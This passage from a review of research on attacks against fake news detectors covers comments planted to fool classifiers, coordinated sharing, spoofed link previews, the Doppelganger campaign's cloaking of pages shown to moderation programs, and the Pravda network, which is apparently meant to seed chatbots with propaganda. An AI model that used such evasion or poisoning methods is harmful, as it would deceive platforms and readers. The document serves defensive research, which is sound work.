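Le and colleagues tested a filter that doesn't require knowing the attack. It deletes a comment if more than one word looks misspelled or if the comment is clearly less related to the article than the headline is. The filter cut the success rates of HotFlip and TextBugger, which relies on typos, by around two thirds. It cut the success rate of a version of MALCOM without fluency and relevance training from near perfect to about 64 percent, and the full version did best against the filter.

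The filter also removed about a third of the real comments that CopyCat had reused. A platform using it would therefore remove many ordinary readers' comments without stopping the best attack.

Existing comments offer some protection. On GossipCop articles with up to 20 comments, MALCOM kept a white-box success rate of at least 80 percent as long as the attacker added two comments for every five already there. An article with 20 real comments would need eight fake ones, which is easy to arrange. At the same ratio, an article with 5,000 comments would need 2,000, unless the detector reads only the first few. Le and colleagues measured their detectors' accuracy using the first ten comments on each article. Against such a detector, posting early would matter more than posting many comments.

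A classifier trained to recognise MALCOM's comments was right 68 percent of the time, and human judges did little better than chance. Suppose an article has ten real comments and ten from MALCOM, and a classifier deletes 70 percent of MALCOM's comments and 30 percent of the real ones. Three fake comments and seven real ones would remain. That is more than two fake comments for every five real ones, so the attack would still work about 80 percent of the time.

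In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Koren, Underwood and colleagues put the accuracy of spotting synthetic comments at 99 percent, but their short 2024 conference paper doesn't describe the test. Le and colleagues used a simple model based on counts of psychological word categories, so a modern classifier could well do much better. But MALCOM's comments come from a small network trained in 2020, and a current language model would write far more convincing ones.

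### Moving real comments from one article to another

An attacker can avoid the problem of synthetic text by reposting something a person wrote. Koren and colleagues refined the CopyCat idea by measuring how much each comment changes a detector's confidence that an article is fake. They ran the detector on the article without comments, then with a single comment. To promote a fake story, they picked comments that had made true stories look more credible, and to discredit a true story, they picked ones that had made fake stories look less credible.

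Some of the borrowed comments matched the target article's topic, while others were generic enough to fit almost any article. In tests on GossipCop and PolitiFact articles against three detectors, one borrowed comment per article matched or beat the CopyCat and MALCOM attacks in nearly all cases. The attack also worked when the comments were chosen using a stand-in detector. On-topic comments worked particularly well for promoting fake news, and all attacks worked better on articles without existing comments.

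The conference paper gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear (a longer journal version followed in 2025). Some of it may come from extra tries, since Koren and colleagues collected several candidate comments for each target, while CopyCat draws one at random. They also took the comments from the dataset used to build the detectors. Still, the finding undermines any defence that looks for machine-written text.

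dEFEND, a detector designed to weigh articles and comments together, resisted better than a RoBERTa classifier of similar accuracy. This is mild evidence that the way a detector combines its inputs matters, and that reading comments doesn't have to make it an easy target.

Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) returned to generated comments in *A New Attack Surface*. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a verdict, to find influential words, then had a language model write natural-sounding comments that included those words. They describe the result as competitive with MALCOM, CopyCat and borrowed comments, with higher success rates.

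### Training against three kinds of malicious comment

Tong and colleagues trained their detector, CogniDir, to withstand comments that use fact distortion, logical confusion or emotional manipulation. For example, under a true report that a town has no new cases of a respiratory illness, a commenter could distort the facts by claiming that the hospital counted 47, confuse the logic by asking why people should still wear masks if nobody is ill, or manipulate emotions by passing on a rumour about hidden deaths.

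Three small or medium-sized language models wrote the comments. The table compares CogniDir with GenFEND, an earlier detector, using F1 averaged over real and fake posts. Weibo16 and Weibo20 contain Chinese social media posts, and RumourEval-19 contains English ones.

| Dataset | Test posts | Detector | Ordinary comments | Malicious comments | Malicious comments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
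| Weibo16 | 182 | GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| Weibo16 | 182 | CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | 296 | GenFEND | 0.892 | 0.640 | 0.761 |
| Weibo20 | 296 | CogniDir | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 55 | GenFEND | 0.662 | 0.456 | 0.606 |
| RumourEval-19 | 55 | CogniDir | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

Among the Weibo16 posts that GenFEND had judged correctly, the attack made it misclassify 36 percent of the real ones and 48 percent of the fake ones.

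In a separate test, emotional comments had the highest average success rate against detectors without special training, at 28 percent, compared with 24 percent for confused logic and 21 percent for distorted facts. The average across all three kinds rose from 14.5 percent with no malicious comments to 28.7 percent with three malicious comments. Malicious comments can't explain the 14.5 percent, so about half of the 28.7 percent probably comes from something else, such as randomness in the test.

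Language models that had not been trained for this task did badly too. The F1 of Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, fell from 0.831 to 0.282 on Weibo16. A program that called every post fake would score about 0.28 there, so the comments may have made the model call every post fake. But with its randomness setting at zero, it scored 0.495 on the same attacked posts. Tong and colleagues call the results stable because the two settings differ by only 0.004 on average for Weibo16, but gains and losses cancel out in that average. Ignoring the signs, the typical difference is about 0.08.

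CogniDir's training adapts to the detector's weak points. After each round, it calculates a vulnerability score for each kind of comment from the detector's accuracy a and q, its typical probability for the correct label:

s = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

Each kind's share of the next round's comments is then proportional to s + 1. Suppose accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for distorted facts, confused logic and emotional comments, and q is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The scores are 0.36, 0.53 and 0.69, and the shares are 30, 33 and 37 percent. With six comments per article, each kind's count rounds to two, the same as an even split.

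This makes one of the paper's results puzzling. Replacing the vulnerability scores with random numbers reportedly lowered F1 by 16 points on average, even though the mix of comments would often have been nearly the same. The benefit of training on malicious comments at all is easier to believe, since F1 fell by 21 points without it.

CogniDir scores slightly higher on Weibo20 with malicious comments than with ordinary ones, which suggests that it may be learning shortcuts from the malicious comments. Malicious comments are written to make true stories seem false or false ones seem true, so a detector trained on them could learn to find the correct label by reversing their claims. It could also learn the habits of the models that wrote them. When Qwen alone wrote the comments for both training and testing, F1 on RumourEval-19 reached 0.924, far above the 0.822 with ordinary comments. Tong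 and colleagues suspected that the detector was learning the model's habits, and used three models to reduce the effect.

The main results don't include the retrained detector's score with honest comments, which would be low if it had learned to contradict commenters. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test comments from unfamiliar language models or real attackers. Borrowed human comments, like the ones Koren and colleagues used, would be a good next test.

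### Coordinated sharing

Some detectors judge a post partly by who shares it. They use a graph neural network, which combines information about the post, the accounts that shared it, and what else those accounts have shared. A false story looks less suspicious if the accounts that spread it usually spread true ones.

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, simulated attackers who exploit this (the first author is not the Wang of the study on mixed true and false stories). The attackers controlled bots with hardly any history, partly automated "cyborg" accounts, and paid crowd workers who had shared more than 20 stories, all of them true. In the main experiment, accounts that had already shared the target story went on to share other stories, which changed the stories it was linked to through shared accounts. The attackers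 added no new shares of the target itself. A reinforcement learning program learned by trial and error which accounts should share which stories.

The table shows the share of targeted fake posts that each type of network misclassified. In the comparison attack, the same kinds of accounts shared stories at random.

| Network | PolitiFact, planned | PolitiFact, random | GossipCop, planned | GossipCop, random |
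|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92% | 45% | 64% | 28% |
| GAT | 33% | 14% | 21% | 6% |
| GraphSAGE | 28% | 13% | 36% | 25% |

GCN, the simplest of the three networks, is clearly a poor choice where attacks are likely. The success rates against the other two may overstate the effect of the attack, because they count every target misclassified afterward, possibly including some the detector had already got wrong. All three networks misclassified 12 to 20 percent of posts before any attack.

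Demotion, or getting real posts labelled fake, was less predictable. Against GCN, the planned attack succeeded on 89 percent of targeted posts on GossipCop but only 31 percent on PolitiFact, where just adding new accounts succeeded on 38 percent.

The attacks worked much less well on popular stories. Using only crowd workers, Wang and colleagues got GCN to misclassify 30 percent of fake PolitiFact posts with fewer than ten shares, but only 6 percent of those with at least 100. On GossipCop the rate fell from 22 to 2 percent. A few dozen accounts can't do much to a story that thousands have shared, so an attacker would have to act early, which is also when a platform most needs to know whether a story is fake.

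The simulated attackers knew the type of network, could see every share on the platform, and knew which posts were true. The simulation also did not include a platform that looks for suspicious accounts. Wang and colleagues advise platforms to watch accounts with good records as closely as obvious bots, and to examine what else the accounts sharing a story have been doing. They also recommend using several different detectors, since none of the three networks was the most robust in every case.

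### Who writes the headline on a link preview

When someone posts a link, most platforms show a preview card with a headline, an image and usually the website's name. Facebook once let users edit the card while composing a post, so anyone could put a false headline on a news outlet's story. *Deceptive Previews* (Stivala and Pellegrino, 2020) reports that Facebook banned such edits in 2017 to curb deceptive previews.

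Even after the ban, the headline on a card did not have to match the one on the article. In 2019, Stivala and Pellegrino tested how ten social networks and ten messaging apps build their cards. The platforms relied mainly on tags in the page's code, even when the tags' text differed from the visible page. The website's owner writes these tags, and ordinary readers don't see them. A publisher can therefore show one headline on social media and another above the article, and a detector that reads only one of them will miss the other.

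Some platforms also used text from the person sharing the link. Pinterest had users supply the title and description, and VK, a Russian social network, asked for text when it couldn't build a card.

Over 14 days, eight of the ten social networks fetched the page only on the day of posting, so their link preview cards were never updated. Twitter and Pinterest fetched it again. If a publisher corrects a false headline, the old one may keep circulating. A publisher can also share a harmless article and later replace it with a false one, while the harmless card remains.

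Someone who cannot edit an article can publish a separate page and control its preview card. On Facebook, Slack and two smaller networks, Xing and Plurk, the card could hide where the link led. An attacker could make Facebook build the whole card from a different website, so that a real headline and outlet name appeared above a link to the attacker's page. Xing and Slack accepted any text as the site's name, so an attacker could have combined an invented headline with a real newspaper's name. On the other 16 platforms, the attacker needed a convincing web address, as the operators of cloned news sites do.

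Stivala and Pellegrino studied phishing and malware, so they didn't measure how a fake news detector would respond. But they found that all 20 platforms identified themselves when fetching a page, which lets a website show the platform one article and its readers another. A detector that works from the platform's copy would then judge a text that no reader sees.

They recommended that platforms always show the real address, rebuild the card whenever a user changes the link, and never put other text in the space for the address. Platforms may have fixed some of these faults since 2019, but *Seeing is (Not) Believing* (2024) examined forged cards for malicious links on 13 social networks and found that they could still evade detection and stay online.

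A detector can guard against much of this by opening the link as an ordinary visitor would and comparing the page's headline with the one on the card. This check doesn't help when a user types a false headline above a genuine card. The article, its source and its card are all authentic. The only false statement is in the user's post, so a detector that reads only the article will miss it.

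## What disinformation campaigns have been seen to do

Investigators of real disinformation campaigns see the finished pages, accounts and servers, but seldom the detector that the campaign may have faced. They have to infer whether the operators wanted to fool readers, a platform's automated checks or both.

### Real news on unreliable sites

Unreliable outlets already copy genuine news to look legitimate, and Horne and colleagues modelled their simulated dilution on this practice. They cite three studies for it and give the example of Infowars, an American conspiracy site, republishing Associated Press articles. The copying is well documented, but this example is hard to trace. One of the three studies, *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, names PBS and CNBC as the mainstream outlets that Infowars copied.

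That study draws on a 2017 BuzzFeed News investigation, *InfoWars Has Republished More Than 1,000 Articles From RT Without Permission*, which found at least 1,014 articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on Infowars. The site had also copied articles from CNN, the BBC and The Guardian. RT is an odd source to copy for a site that wants to look like a sober news organisation. The two copied articles that drew the most attention appeared beside advertisements for Infowars products, so a wish for free content to advertise around explains the copying at least as well as a wish to look credible.

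The second study, *Different Spirals of Sameness* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019), compared 713,000 articles from 194 outlets. When nearly identical articles appeared within five days of each other, the researchers counted the earliest as the original and the rest as copies. A group of right-wing and conspiracy sites had copied 2,477 articles from mainstream American outlets. The Drudge Report accounted for 2,038 of these and Western Journal for 160. The other sites had copied the remaining 279, mostly reports of things Donald Trump had said. The Drudge Report is mostly links to other outlets' stories, so many of its "copies" may be articles that the researchers' program collected by following a link. Without the Drudge Report, the total is 439 articles in ten months.

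The third study, *Ecosystem or Echo-System?* (Starbird, Arif and colleagues, 2018), looked at stories attacking the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. It found that some alternative sites act as news agencies for others. This is also copying, but it doesn't make any of the sites look mainstream.

Comparing texts and publication times can show who copied whom, but not why. Horne and colleagues list fooling automated methods and reaching new readers as possible motives. In *Different Spirals of Sameness*, they say that motives may be impossible to assess from outside. The outlets they describe copied whole articles and placed them next to false ones. The researchers knew of no outlet that mixed real sentences into a false article, which is what their simulation did.

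The headlines give a better clue to the motive. Freedom Daily took a USA Today report that the new chair of a congressional committee would play down the Russia investigation and gave it the headline "BREAKING Trey Gowdy Exposes Massive Scam By Hillary And Obama". Infowars took an RT story in which the pope warned against populist leaders like Hitler and retitled it "Pope Francis Compares Donald Trump To Hitler", although the pope had said he would wait and see how Trump acted. *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* found that several alternative outlets, including The Gateway Pundit and Truthfeed, consistently added negative and biased words to the headlines they changed. A publisher worried about a style-based detector would remove such words, so these edits were almost certainly meant for readers.

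### Doppelganger's cloned newspapers

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that has published false articles on copies of real news sites since at least May 2022. In *Doppelganger*, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) exposed and named the campaign for the research group EU DisinfoLab, after two German news organisations had reported parts of it. They found clones of 17 outlets, including The Guardian, Reuters and the Italian agency Ansa. Germany was the main target, with 46 of the 56 false web addresses on their list imitating eight German outlets, such as Bild and Der Spiegel.

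The clones reproduced the design of the originals, so the address was the main giveaway. Some addresses had a different ending, such as ".ltd" or ".pro" instead of Der Spiegel's ".de". Others had a changed or missing letter, as in "blld" for Bild, "delfl" for the Baltic site Delfi and "20minuts" for the French paper 20 Minutes. In 36 of the 56 listed addresses, the outlet's name is spelled correctly and only the part after it differs.

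Matching addresses against a list of known outlets would expose all 56. The disguise is therefore much better at fooling readers, who seldom study an address, than at fooling automated checks. The experiments with swapped outlet names suggest that a cloned masthead might also sway a model that judges screenshots, but nothing indicates that the operators intended this.

They also took little care over the wording. Many articles contained grammatical errors or traces of machine translation, and some were so crude that they read like parody, such as one about a German family who liked Siberia so much that they applied for citizenship.

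The operators put more effort into making the clones support one another. In July 2022, a clone of the Ukrainian news agency RBC polled visitors on which country they would like to live in. Days later, a clone of Bild reported that 68 percent of Ukrainian respondents had chosen Russia. (In similar polls on another Bild clone, the results were in the page's code before anyone voted, and added up to 95 percent.) A detector that looks up evidence could mistake the RBC clone for a source that confirms the Bild clone's report, but it would have to find the page, and search engines generally didn't list the clones.

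Alaphilippe and colleagues worked from public material such as Facebook's advertising library, domain registrations and data embedded in the videos. The videos were made on computers set to Russian, one of which had its clock set to a Siberian time zone. The researchers thought this pointed to Russia but could not rule out that someone was trying to frame Russia.

American investigators later obtained internal documents. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent attributes the clones to two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, working under Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Vladimir Putin's administration. The agent needed to show only probable cause to support the seizure of 32 domains, but the affidavit gives specific evidence. Social Design Agency had invoices for translating files whose names matched headlines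 on clones of The Washington Post and Fox News. The Washington Post clone, whose address ended in ".pm", published its articles under the names and photographs of real reporters. The FBI searched the genuine site for the same articles and didn't find them.

Investigators also obtained records from Meta under a warrant. The records showed Facebook pages with names such as "CNN California", and advertisements that attacked American politicians with images and videos the operators had apparently made with AI tools.

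The documents show that the operators cared about platforms' defences as well as readers. One document describes how social media companies had identified the clones as suspicious and blocked them. The operators responded with a plan to post 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany. Another plan was to use many "perishable" accounts, and a third was to spread 200 Twitter accounts over the 50 American states and run them through servers in the United States to hide their Russian origin. All three plans involve more accounts or better-hidden ones, and none involves rewording articles to get past a classifier.

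One document does recommend "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". This advice was more likely meant to make the material easier for readers to believe than to fool detectors by dilution, since the campaign aimed to convince Americans that the official media were hiding the truth from them.

It is unclear how well any of this worked. Alaphilippe and colleagues called the 2022 operation a failure because most of its engagement came from fake likes that the operators had paid for. According to Euronews (2024), the non-profit AI Forensics later counted 3,826 pages of pro-Russian propaganda that reached 38 million users between August 2023 and March 2024, though reach is weak evidence of how many people believed it.

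The campaign continued after it was exposed. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found it still running in Germany despite countermeasures. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* describes operators who register imitation web addresses in batches and tie them to the campaign's own news brand, RRN, which now uses a Turkish web address.

### A harmless page for the moderator

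Cloaking means showing different visitors different pages at the same web address. The security company Infoblox says criminals use it to get around advertising rules and to pick out victims.

Doppelganger used a simple form of concealment from the start. In 2022, a false article appeared only at its full address, and anyone who shortened the address to the front page landed on the genuine outlet's site. Visitors from outside Germany who followed a link to a German article saw "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. By 2024, the front page of the Washington Post clone was blank or showed an error, while links to single articles still worked.

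Qurium, the Swedish foundation that had worked with EU DisinfoLab, revealed a more elaborate system in its technical report *When Kehr meets VexTrio*. The link in a post or advertisement leads to a disposable address, where a server estimates whether the visitor is a person or a platform's moderation program. It sends the program to harmless content, while a person is automatically redirected through several more addresses to the false article.

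Qurium collected data on almost 3,000 Doppelganger addresses and noticed that new servers could also redirect links from weeks or months earlier, which suggested that the servers shared a system. A distinctive piece of code in the first redirection and a search of criminal forums led the investigators to a commercial service called Kehr. Over four months they found about 180 internet addresses running Kehr's software and estimated that Doppelganger had used 40 percent of them. Other customers were hiding cryptocurrency and dating scams.

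This is the clearest documented attempt to fool automated checks. A publisher who only wanted to deceive readers would have no reason to detect moderation programs and send them elsewhere. Kehr advertised its ability to get past moderation in a forum called FB-Killa, short for "Facebook Killer". Qurium concludes that the service lets content bypass automatic and manual moderation on Facebook. The redirections are well documented, but Qurium could not see Facebook's internal data, so we don't know how often they worked. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported in 2025 that Kremlin-backed campaigns were using this kind of advertising technology to get past moderation, but its report seems to rely at least partly on Qurium's research.

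Cloaking can defeat even an excellent detector. If the server sends the detector a harmless page instead of the false article, "harmless" is the correct label. Adversarial training can't help, because the false article, unlike hidden text, never reaches the detector. To counter cloaking, a platform has to open links in a way the server can't distinguish from a visit by an ordinary reader in the targeted country. None of the platforms in the link preview tests did this.

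Investigators can also target a campaign's servers. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) showed in July that the Doppelganger campaign was running from large European data centres. Within weeks, one company shut down two of the hosting services involved and another cut off the network connection. During August, the campaign moved its entry points to other providers.

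### Websites that feed chatbots

Some recent sites may be meant more for language models than for people. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers, so researchers suspect that the operators want chatbots to pick up the material, either during training or through a web search. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the high volume and small audience, which cheap automation could produce without any such plan.

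Measurements of the effect differ widely. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that about a third of the answers repeated them. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only about 5 percent of the answers repeated false claims and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had written little about.

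Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false story was true, and others imitated a propagandist asking for help, so its figure is closer to a stress test than to what an ordinary user would see. Neither study shows that the network changed a model's training, since a chatbot with web search can find one of the network's pages. Both studies used chatbots from early 2025, which are long out of date, and tested their answers to questions, not their verdicts on whether an article is real.

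A campaign can fill a gap in search results without any special wording. By republishing a report many times, it can also easily produce the identical copies that some models wrongly treat as independent confirmation.

### The missing word-level attacks

None of these investigations documents a campaign that used the optimised text attacks described in the research papers, such as searching for a synonym that flips a detector's label or planting comments tuned to a classifier. Doppelganger's operators did write comments in advance (ten for each article in a plan aimed at Ukraine), but the comments were meant to spread the articles among readers.

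One explanation is that campaigns don't need such attacks. The obstacles described in Social Design Agency's documents were blocked domains and deleted accounts, which a campaign can replace with new ones but can't fix by rewording its text. A rented cloaking service also hides the text from the detector.

The other explanation is that investigators wouldn't notice. They can't submit an article to a platform's detector and see its score. If an operator has a language model tone down a false story, the result looks like any other soberly written article, and investigators don't have the earlier draft to compare it with. A successful attack also leaves no public record, because the article isn't removed. Doppelganger was unusually easy to discover because real newspapers found their own names on articles they hadn't written. A site that publishes calm, false stories under a name of its own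 gives no newspaper a reason to complain.

The internal documents also can't show whether campaigns tested their wording against detectors. The US Department of Justice chose them to justify seizing domains, and notes about which words affect a classifier would not have helped that case. The platforms are better placed to find out. A word-by-word search leaves dozens or hundreds of nearly identical versions of one story in the logs of the detector under attack, and only the company that runs the detector can look for them. An attacker who practises on a stand-in detector and submits only the finished text would not leave these near-copies in the logs.

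## Whether human inspection catches the manipulation

A person may still notice that something is wrong with an article that fools a detector. They can check whether the text is odd, whether a machine wrote it, whether someone altered it, and whether it is false. An article can have some of these properties without the others. For example, if someone changes a true headline to the false "Council cancels bridge repairs", the new headline still reads naturally and could be a person's work. A newspaper's weather report may be written by a machine and still be true.

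In most studies, participants answered only one of these questions. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked whether a computer had altered a text and how clear and grammatical it was. The second question comes closest to asking whether the text was odd. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, asked whether AI had played any part in a post. Le and colleagues had crowd workers look for machine-written comments, and Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people look for machine-written articles. Schuster and colleagues tested whether people recognise false news, as did *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023).

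| Study | Question | Target items caught | Other items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Did a computer alter this review? | 60% | 21% |
| Joos and colleagues | Did AI help with this post? | 43% | 22% |
| Le and colleagues | Did a machine write this comment? | 61% | 42% |
| Russell and colleagues, people who don't write with AI | Did a machine write this article? | 57% | 52% |
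| Russell and colleagues, frequent users | Did a machine write this article? | 93% | 3% |
| Schuster and colleagues, negated articles | Is this article real or fake? | 59% | 9% |
| *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, rewritten fakes | Is this item factual? | 24% | not measured |

The share of manipulated articles that people catch means little without their false alarm rate, because someone who flags every article will catch all the manipulated ones. If the two rates are equal, people are doing no better than guessing.

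### Misspellings, odd synonyms and smooth ones

Readers can spot a misspelling without any further information because they know how the word should be spelled. Le and colleagues give the example of "f@ke" for "fake", which a spelling filter or a quick look can catch. Dyrmishi and colleagues left attacks on single letters out of their experiment for this reason. If the attacker substitutes a correctly spelled word instead, the reader has to notice that it doesn't fit.

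In one study, 378 participants read short reviews of films and businesses, some of them altered by one of nine word-swapping attacks, including BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler. Each person first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and never two versions of the same text. Participants suspected between 46.5 and 68.5 percent of the altered texts, depending on the attack. In the altered texts they suspected, they identified 45 percent of the changed words.

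Suspicion depended heavily on whether the text still made sense. Participants suspected 86.8 percent of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5 percent of those they found very clear, barely more than the 21.4 percent for original texts. People seem to notice damage to the meaning rather than the change itself, so a substitution that keeps the text clear is hard for them to spot.

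The paper also reports that grammar errors made altered texts *less* suspicious, which surprised its authors. They may have read the answers backwards. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Reversed answers would also explain why the attack reported to have the most errors introduced the fewest when participants compared its texts with the originals, and why the attack reported to have the fewest introduced the most.

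For news, Dyrmishi and colleagues go too far in concluding that these attacks are impractical wherever people check the text. Their participants missed four in ten altered texts even though they knew what to look for, and most posts on a large platform appear without anyone reading them first. The reviews in the study were also no longer than 50 words. Participants were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, so a few swaps in a long article would probably be harder to notice.

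### Text that a language model has polished

Joos and colleagues tested more fluent changes. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, refine them. Each of 214 participants judged one original and three altered posts. Participants were right in 49.1 percent of the 856 judgments, and the researchers conclude that readers could barely tell the difference.

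The participants' score understates their ability to spot altered posts, because three quarters of the posts were altered, participants tended to assume a human author, and "don't know" counted against them. They attributed 43.0 percent of the altered posts to AI but only 22.4 percent of the originals, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The false alarm rate is nearly the same as in the word-swapping experiment, but the catch rate is 17 percentage points lower. The comparison is rough because the texts and participants differ, but it fits the idea that fluent rewriting is harder to spot than clumsy word substitution.

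One of the four instructions to the model was to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated the resulting posts as slightly more trustworthy than lightly polished ones, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, even though the original authors hadn't checked the new ideas.

Even replacing a whole post may go unnoticed. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, built a browser extension that swaps the title, text, image and comments of a Reddit post while the web address stays the same. They showed 219 people either two genuine posts or two replaced ones, and warned roughly half of the participants that the content might have changed. People who saw the replaced posts didn't report noticing more alterations than people who saw the genuine ones, even after a warning.

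Mao and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which can show that any difference is smaller than a chosen limit, whereas an ordinary test can only fail to find a difference. They ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, but they chose that limit after collecting the data. A difference just below it would still let someone pick out the replaced post in almost 64 percent of pairs, so people may have had some modest ability. One of the genuine posts also looked odd because its owner had deleted the title and text. The replacements were real posts from the same community, so their wording contained no signs of manipulation for readers to notice.

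### Comments and articles written by machines

Le and colleagues tested whether people can recognise comments written by their program MALCOM to mislead detectors. They recruited over 100 crowd workers and discarded any answer given in under 30 seconds. The p-value in the table is the probability that people who were only guessing would do at least as well as these workers did.

| Task | Correct | Responses | p-value |
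|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a machine-written comment | 60.9% | 46 | 0.068 |
| Recognise a human-written comment | 58.2% | 56 | 0.111 |
| Given one of each, pick the machine's | 54.2% | 120 | 0.181 |

None of these results is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but that doesn't prove that people can't spot the manipulation. With 46 responses, the workers needed 29 correct answers to reach significance, and they gave 28. If their true accuracy were 60 percent, they would reach significance only about four times in ten with 46 responses, and about eight times in ten with 150. Across all three tasks, about 57 percent of the answers were correct. If the responses were independent, guessing would do that well only about one time in 40, so the workers were probably a little better than chance.

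A little better than chance is of no practical use when planted comments are rare. Suppose a moderator checks 1,000 comments, 50 of them planted, with the accuracy in the table:

- Planted comments caught: 0.609 × 50 ≈ 30
- Genuine comments wrongly flagged: (1 − 0.582) × 950 ≈ 397

Only 7 percent of the 427 flagged comments are planted, compared with 5 percent of all comments. If the moderator deletes everything flagged, 397 readers lose their comments and 20 planted ones remain.

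People who often use language models for writing can do much better. Russell and colleagues tested people on 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro from the title and subtitle of a human-written article. Four people who never used language models for writing felt confident but did little better than chance. Five people who often did so misjudged only one of the 300 articles by majority vote. They relied on words the models often use, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. If the moderator did as well as these five did individually on the first 60 articles, he or she would catch 46 of the 50 planted comments and wrongly flag about 32 genuine ones.

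Results from five people show how well readers can do but not how well they typically do, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because they resembled an early top scorer. Short comments also offer fewer clues than articles. People who can spot text from older models may also miss text from newer ones. One of the five caught at least 87 percent of the articles by the two older models but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound more human.

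Even knowing for certain whether a machine wrote a story reveals little about whether the story is true. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 newspaper articles from summer 2025 with Pangram, a program that matched the five experts almost exactly in the other study. About 9 percent of the articles were partly or wholly machine-written, and publishers seldom disclosed this. These articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims, so machine writing is a good reason to check a story but not to reject it.

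For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 participants on their website JudgeGPT. Participants used one slider to rate whether a text was written by a human or a machine, and a separate one to rate whether it was legitimate or fake. Ratings on the human-or-machine slider didn't differ significantly between machine-written and human-written texts. But about 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to reveal a modest difference. The paper gives no overall figure for how well people told true texts from false ones.

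Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when tired participants increasingly chose "fake". Fatigue is plausible, and it would be a serious problem for a moderator with 1,000 comments to read. However, the paper states that everyone judged at least five texts, while its totals average 2.2 per person, so it is unclear how many people reached a thirtieth text.

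People also miss many fakes when the news includes pictures. In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), 112 graduate students judged pairs of news images and captions, with three students judging each pair. By majority vote, they recognised 97 percent of the real pairs but only 45.8 percent of the generated ones.

### Recognising false news

The ten crowd workers in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* labelled news items "factual" or "nonfactual" without looking anything up. They caught 40.7 percent of false stories written by people, 38.4 percent of ChatGPT's paraphrases of such stories, and 24.2 percent of the versions ChatGPT rewrote to be more convincing. Every item was false, so the study did not measure how often people mistake true stories for false ones, and a reader who trusts most news would score close to zero. The drop in detection is more informative than the rates themselves, because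 the same ten people judged both the human-written stories and the convincing rewrites, and nine of them did worse on the rewrites.

Human readers did worst on news in which ChatGPT had invented details such as names, dates and numbers, catching only 9.6 percent of it. GPT-4 caught 10.0 percent. Neither the readers nor GPT-4 had anything to compare the details with.

Schuster and colleagues gave people a much easier task. Participants read articles from the negation experiment with the negations highlighted, and each altered article contained two changes. They recognised 91 percent of the untouched articles as real but also accepted 41 percent of the altered ones. Some of those errors were harmless because the edits didn't always reverse the meaning.

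Professionals might do better, but hardly anyone has tested them, and there seems to be no test of fact-checkers on deliberately manipulated news. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a very small study, professional journalists used an AI tool to turn articles into scripts for short videos. The tool introduced four of the six major errors in the scripts, and the journalists didn't catch those four before filming. One script included the meaningless phrase "training railings", and the journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study shows how easily professionals trust fluent text, but it doesn't show how they would cope with an attack, because nobody was trying to deceive them and many of the errors were stilted dialogue rather than false statements.

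### Why a changed article looks ordinary

Manipulation is hard to spot mainly because a reader normally sees only the altered version and has no original to compare it with. People who grade attacks for researchers have a much easier job. For *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, linguists compared 199 short texts with two altered versions of each, with every change marked in colour.

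People can be strict judges of altered text when they see both versions. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in the robustness competition that used the BODEGA test bench, manual graders found that only 11 percent of the altered texts had kept their meaning. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), three experts judged whether two texts stated the same fact and were right 87 to 94 percent of the time, but the task was easy because the texts that didn't match were random pairs rather than subtle alterations.

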